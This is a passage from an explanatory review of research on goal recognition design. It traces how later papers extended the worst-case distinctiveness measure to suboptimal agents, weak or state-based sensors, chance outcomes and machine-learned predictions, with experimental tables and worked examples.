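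| Domain | Hidden, budget 0 | Hidden, budget 3 | Coarse, budget 0 | Coarse, budget 3 | Noisy, budget 0 | Noisy, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 13.9 (100%) | 16.5 (100%) | 14.9 (100%) | 17.6 (100%) | 15.9 (100%) | 18.0 (100%) |
| IPC-Grid+ | 9.6 (100%) | 12.7 (100%) | 9.5 (100%) | 12.6 (40%) | 10.5 (22%) | none solved |
| Block-stacking | 9.5 (80%) | 13.2 (30%) | 10.5 (100%) | 12.9 (20%) | 11.7 (14%) | none solved |
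| Logistics | 9.5 (60%) | 13.0 (30%) | 11.7 (20%) | 13.2 (16%) | 13.4 (10%) | none solved |
| Intrusion detection | 3.5 (100%) | 5.1 (100%) | 3.1 (100%) | 5.5 (80%) | 6.3 (30%) | none solved |
| Depots | 2.3 (80%) | 5.1 (20%) | 7.0 (20%) | none solved | 7.5 (11%) | none solved |
| Campus | 2.3 (100%) | 5.3 (100%) | 2.9 (70%) | 5.4 (40%) | 6.2 (20%) | none solved |

With noisy sensors and even a budget of 1, the planner solved no problems outside grid navigation. Keren and colleagues write elsewhere in the article that common-declare solved every problem in all sensor settings, but their table contradicts this, even for optimal agents.

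These averages also leave out unsolved problems, which can make poor sensors appear to help the observer. In Depots with a budget of 3, the average wcd is 8.5 with a full view but 5.1 with hidden actions. Hiding actions cannot lower the wcd of any problem, but the planner solved only a fifth of the problems with hidden actions, probably the easier ones. Unsolved problems do not explain the results in intrusion detection, where the average for optimal agents falls from 3.5 with hidden actions to 3.1 with coarse sensors, although the planner solved every problem in both settings. The refinement theorem rules out such a fall on the same problems, because each coarse model in these tests is a weakened version of a model with hidden actions.

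Grid navigation is the only domain with complete results. Noisy sensors alone raise its average from 10.1 to 15.9, and a budget of 3 alone raises it to 12.1. Together they raise it by 7.9, to 18.0, and that increase is almost exactly the sum of the two separate ones.

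## What did later work on chance outcomes take over, and what did it change?

The work on suboptimal agents and weak sensors still assumed, as the first model did, that an action always has the outcome the agent intends. Wayllace, Hou and colleagues (2016) dropped this assumption in *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes*. They cite the extensions by Keren, Gal and Karpas as relaxing the other assumptions and thank Keren for sharing solver code, but they build on the 2014 model rather than on those extensions. Separate, later papers added weak sensors and suboptimal agents to the stochastic model.

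### From plans to policies

A robot heading for the left corner of the airport could plan to move up four times and then left twice. If its wheels spin on the third move and it stays in place, the same list of moves leaves it one cell short of the corner. An agent whose moves can fail therefore needs a rule for what to do in every cell it might reach.

Wayllace and colleagues therefore use a Markov decision process, the standard model for planning when outcomes depend on chance. For each state s and action a, it gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that the agent ends up in state s′. Instead of a plan, the agent follows a policy, which assigns an action to each state. An optimal policy has the lowest expected cost, V, which satisfies the Bellman equation:

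V(s) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [C(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

The sum runs over all states s′ to which the action might lead. The expected cost from a state is the cost of the best next action plus the expected cost of the actions that follow. If every move in the airport succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot in place, one step takes 1/0.9, or about 1.11, attempts on average, so the six-step route to a corner has an expected cost of 6.67.

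A policy prefix assigns actions to only some of the states, beginning with the initial one. It is non-distinctive if optimal policies for two different goals agree with it in all of those states. The 2016 paper defines the wcd as the highest expected cost, over all non-distinctive prefixes, of leaving the states that the prefix covers. In the open airport, the non-distinctive prefix with the highest expected cost assigns "move up" to the four cells below the top wall, so the wcd is 4 × 1.11 = 4.44.

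Wayllace and colleagues chose an average because a run may have no maximum length, as a robot could keep slipping indefinitely. This weakens the guarantee that the deterministic wcd gave. In 34% of runs, at least one of the four upward moves fails at the first attempt, and the goal stays hidden for five actions or more, which is longer than the wcd. "Worst case" now refers only to the agent's choice of policy. In their model of noisy sensors, Keren, Gal and Karpas had instead assumed the least helpful reading every time.

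To calculate the wcd, the 2016 algorithm finds all optimal policies for each goal. For each pair of goals, it collects the choices that the two sets of policies share, builds every possible prefix from them and calculates each prefix's expected cost. The designer may then remove up to k actions, provided that no goal's expected cost rises. The search skips any set of removals that does not affect a pair of goals responsible for the current wcd. Skipping these sets cut the run time by up to 82%.

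The tests used 16 problems from the four domains of the 2014 paper, again with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of staying put. One removal lowered the wcd in five problems, and two removals lowered it in eight. These tests show little about the effects of chance, because a slip that leaves the agent in place multiplies the cost of every route by the same factor and gives no agent a reason to change its route. Every wcd in the results is a whole number divided by 0.9, as in the airport.

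### The 2016 definition comes out too low

A year later, Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), in *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems*, reported that the 2016 definition did not match its intended meaning, the largest expected number of actions an agent can take before revealing its goal. Their counterexample has three goals, here called A, B and C. The first action is the same for every agent and leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The agents then behave as follows:

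- **In state 1**, agents heading for B or C move on to state 2, while an agent heading for A does something else.
- **In state 2**, agents heading for A or C move on to state 3, while an agent heading for B does something else.
- **In state 3**, agents heading for A and C part ways.

An agent heading for C can always hide its goal for two actions. If it lands in state 1, its second action also fits B, and if it lands in state 2, its second action also fits A. The wcd should therefore be 2. But the 2016 definition compares one pair of goals at a time. For B and C, the ambiguity lasts two actions from state 1 but only one from state 2, an average of 1.5. The average is also 1.5 for A and C, and 1 for A and B, so the definition gives a wcd of 1.5.

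The deterministic models do not have this problem, because a path without chance branches is ambiguous exactly when some pair of goals fits it.

The repaired measure, all-goals wcd, covers all goals at once. The calculation pairs each state with the set of goals that still fit the agent's history. An agent that reached state 3 directly from state 2 could be heading for A or C, while one that passed through state 1 first must be heading for C. These two cases become separate states in an enlarged Markov decision process. A version of the Bellman equation that maximises cost then gives the wcd in one calculation. The enlarged process can have up to 2ⁿ copies of each state for n goals, but many of them may be unreachable.

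The new value is never lower than the old one, and the two are equal when there are only two goals. In the 2017 tests, they differed in four of the 17 problems that both methods finished. All four came from domains where a failed action can take the agent somewhere else, such as a truck that arrives in the wrong city. The new calculation was also up to three orders of magnitude faster. With two removals allowed, one grid problem took 5 seconds instead of 13,739.

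The same paper added expected-case distinctiveness, or ecd, which weights ambiguous behaviour by how likely each goal is. A designer might take these likelihoods from user profiles. The ecd is never higher than the all-goals wcd, and it can fall when an improvement leaves the wcd unchanged. In one grid, the best single removal left the wcd at 10 but lowered the ecd from 10 to 8.9, because it shortened some ambiguous routes but not the longest.

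In tests on 22 problems, one removal lowered the all-goals wcd in five of them, and two removals lowered it in eight. Three of the five domains showed no improvement. Each goal there had only one or two optimal policies, so any removal that affected them would have raised the cost of reaching the goal.

### Sensors that register places instead of actions

Later work on chance outcomes took over the work on weak sensors through direct collaboration between the two groups. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (Wayllace 2019), a summary of doctoral research, traces the model combining weak sensors with chance outcomes to a 2018 workshop paper written with Keren, Yeoh, Gal and Karpas. *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (Wayllace, Keren and colleagues 2020), co-written with Gal and Karpas, gives a fuller version. It presents its model as a generalisation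 of both the deterministic work on weak sensors and the stochastic work in which the observer has a full view.

The 2020 model keeps the idea that different events can look the same to the observer, and it still uses sensor refinement to separate them. But observations now come from states instead of actions, so a move between two states that look alike goes unnoticed, much like an action with an empty token. Each state produces exactly one observation, so the definition has no counterpart to the noisy sensors of 2016.

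Wayllace's dissertation, *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (2021), explains that an observer in a deterministic world can infer an action from the states before and after it, but cannot do so reliably when outcomes depend on chance. A robot that turns left may have meant to, or its wheels may have slipped. The stochastic models of 2016 and 2017 had assumed that the observer sees which action the agent chose, even if the action fails.

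A small example from the 2020 paper shows how much this matters. Suppose a building has two halls joined by a passage, with goal 0 beyond hall 1 and goal 1 beyond hall 2. Agents choose a hall at the entrance but do not always arrive in the one they chose:

- An agent heading for goal 0 aims for hall 1 and ends up in hall 2 10% of the time.
- An agent heading for goal 1 aims for hall 2 and ends up in hall 1 20% of the time.

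An agent in the wrong hall then crosses to the other one. If the observer could see the agent's choice at the entrance, the wcd would be 0. But if a single camera covers both halls and the observer cannot tell them apart, an agent heading for goal 1 hides its goal for one action if it reaches the right hall and for two if it has to cross, so the wcd is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Sensor refinement lets the observer tell the halls apart, so crossing reveals the goal and the wcd falls to 1. It cannot fall further, because agents with either goal can end up in either hall.

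The paper itself gives 2.2 and 2.0 for this example. Its calculation also counts the action that reveals the goal, which its formal definition of the wcd leaves out. A 2022 paper by Wayllace and Yeoh assigns that action a cost of zero, which removes the discrepancy.

The 2020 experiments used 40 problems from five domains, including one in which an attacker moves through a computer network. The designer could make up to three changes, and each run could take up to two days. One change lowered the wcd in 83% of the problems and two changes in 97%. Across all limits on the number of changes, sensor refinement alone lowered it in 79% of the cases and removing actions in 57%. The largest drops were from 79 to 38 with sensor refinement and from 79 to 48 with removals.

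Combining the two kinds of change worked better than using either alone in 19% of the problems with two changes, and in 35% of those that finished with three. In the 2016 deterministic tests, the best solution to each problem used only one kind.

The definitions in the 2020 paper allow for suboptimal agents, but its algorithm handles only optimal ones. The algorithm pools the optimal policies for all goals, which can create loops that no real agent would follow. In the example, agents with different goals cross between the halls in opposite directions, so a calculation that maximises cost could alternate between the two crossings forever. To avoid this, the algorithm first tracks which goals each action fits, as if the observer had a full view. This removes the loop because no single optimal policy contains both crossings.

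### A limit on wrong actions instead of their cost

Wayllace and Yeoh (2022), in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents*, allowed agents to stray from the optimal policy. Instead of the diversion budget used by Keren and colleagues, they limited the number of suboptimal actions, so a policy is legal if it contains at most m of them, regardless of their cost.

The two limits admit different behaviour even without chance. Suppose a straight corridor leads to a gate in four steps, and compare a diversion budget of 2 with a limit of one suboptimal action:

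| What the passenger does | Extra steps | Diversion budget of 2 | At most one suboptimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns into a one-way loop that reaches the gate after 12 steps | 8 | not legal | legal |
| Walks round two pillars, at one extra step each | 2 | legal | not legal |
| Steps into a side room and back out | 2 | legal | not legal |

The loop takes only one wrong decision, because a passenger inside it can only carry on, while each pillar takes a separate wrong decision. No value of m allows the side room, because a policy always assigns the same action to the same state. A passenger who returned to the corridor would enter the side room again and never reach the gate. The new limit therefore excludes the pacing back and forth that raised the wcd in the deterministic model.

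Wayllace and Yeoh support their choice by citing theories that people are close to optimal in perceptual decisions. They expect artificial agents to deviate from the optimum too, because no agent can account for everything in its world. Completely erratic behaviour seemed unrealistic to them and could make the wcd infinite. They first tried ranking policies by cost and keeping the best few, but many of these differed only in states the agent would never reach, and the ranking sometimes left out policies that cost the same as those it kept. Their program still has a loose cost limit, dropping policies that cost more than five times the optimum.

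None of these reasons concerns the diversion budget, and the paper cites the 2015 work only in a list of earlier research. Both approaches enlarge the set of legal behaviour, but the later paper does not attribute this idea to the earlier work. The new model also does not treat the deceptive agents of 2015 as a special case. In 2019 Wayllace planned to use suboptimality to model deception in cybersecurity, but the 2022 paper assumes that agents do not know anyone is watching.

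The paper also changes the wcd to add up costs to the observer instead of the agent. The observer may care more about the number of actions than the energy the agent spends on them. Wayllace and Yeoh present this as a departure from the 2019 article by Keren, Gal and Karpas. The change made no difference in Wayllace and Yeoh's tests, where every action had a cost of 1 for both the agent and the observer.

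Suboptimal agents make the wcd much harder to compute. Two legal policies for the same goal can move between the same two states in opposite directions, so tracking the remaining goals no longer removes the loops. An exact algorithm has to list the legal policies and evaluate them separately or in groups that share the same ambiguous part. Some test problems had more than 500,000 legal policies.

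Wayllace and Yeoh tested 39 problems with a limit of 52 hours per run. The table shows how many of them improved with one, two and three changes:

| Observer's view and type of change | At most one suboptimal action | At most two |
|---|---|---|
| Full view, removing actions | 20, 20, 23 | 16, 19, 19 |
| Partial view, removing actions | 22, 26, 22 | 15, 20, 17 |
| Partial view, refining sensors | 18, 18, 17 | 11, 15, 14 |

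When the observer has only a partial view, some counts are lower with three changes because fewer runs finished in time. In a domain where actions could have up to six outcomes, only the smallest problem finished.

Removing actions improved more problems than refining sensors did, the reverse of the 2020 result for optimal agents. This is probably because suboptimal agents use actions that no optimal policy needs, and the designer can remove these without making any goal harder to reach. In one of the paper's examples, removing two such actions lowers the wcd from 1.5 to 1.1, while a designer who assumed optimal agents would have removed nothing.

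### Learning to predict the wcd

Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning*, question whether either limit describes people well. Keren and Yeoh are co-authors, and the final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. An earlier version, *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, criticises both the 2015 and the 2022 papers for allowing only limited deviations from optimal behaviour. It argues that people often deviate systematically, for example by giving too much weight to immediate rewards.

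For each goal, the method takes the path that a chosen model of behaviour predicts, then counts the opening actions these paths share. This changes the meaning of the wcd, which no longer covers every legal plan. In the open airport, two predicted optimal paths could share from zero to four steps, depending on which of the 15 optimal plans to each corner the model predicts.

To avoid repeating this calculation for every possible redesign, the team trained a neural network to estimate the wcd from the layout. In the earlier version, the training and validation data came from 150,000 random grids. On 13-by-13 grids with optimal agents, the mean squared error was about 0.18, or a typical error of roughly 0.4 of a step. The method then chooses which cells to block or unblock using the network's gradients, which indicate how each change in the layout would affect the estimate.

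On six-by-six grids, the method lowered the wcd about as much as exhaustive search did. With the largest budget, it took 0.2 seconds, while exhaustive search took 2 seconds. On 13-by-13 grids, neither exhaustive search nor the pruned search of 2014 finished a single problem within an hour. The new method lowered the wcd more on these grids than greedy searches did, which make the best single change at each step.

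The team also had 200 online workers navigate small grids and trained a model on their moves. It predicted 84% of the moves in the test set, while a model that assumed shortest paths predicted 71%. The shortest-path model may have missed some moves because people chose a different route of the same length, so the gap does not measure suboptimality alone.

In a second experiment, workers navigated 30 grids in one of four versions. People with different goals generally shared the fewest actions in the grids redesigned with the learned model of human behaviour. An inference program also recognised people's goals more accurately in the redesigned grids. The workers saw only their own goal, with the other shown as a blocked cell, so the experiment did not test people trying to mislead an observer.

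A learned estimate cannot guarantee that a goal will be clear after a given number of actions. A small average error still allows large errors on particular layouts, and a search for low estimates will tend to favour layouts whose wcd the network underestimates. The older methods are slow because they calculate wcd directly for every candidate, but a designer can do this once to check the final layout. The result still depends on how accurate the model of behaviour is, and people who act differently from its predictions may hide their goals for longer. The earlier version also assumes that the observer sees everything and leaves partial observability to future work.
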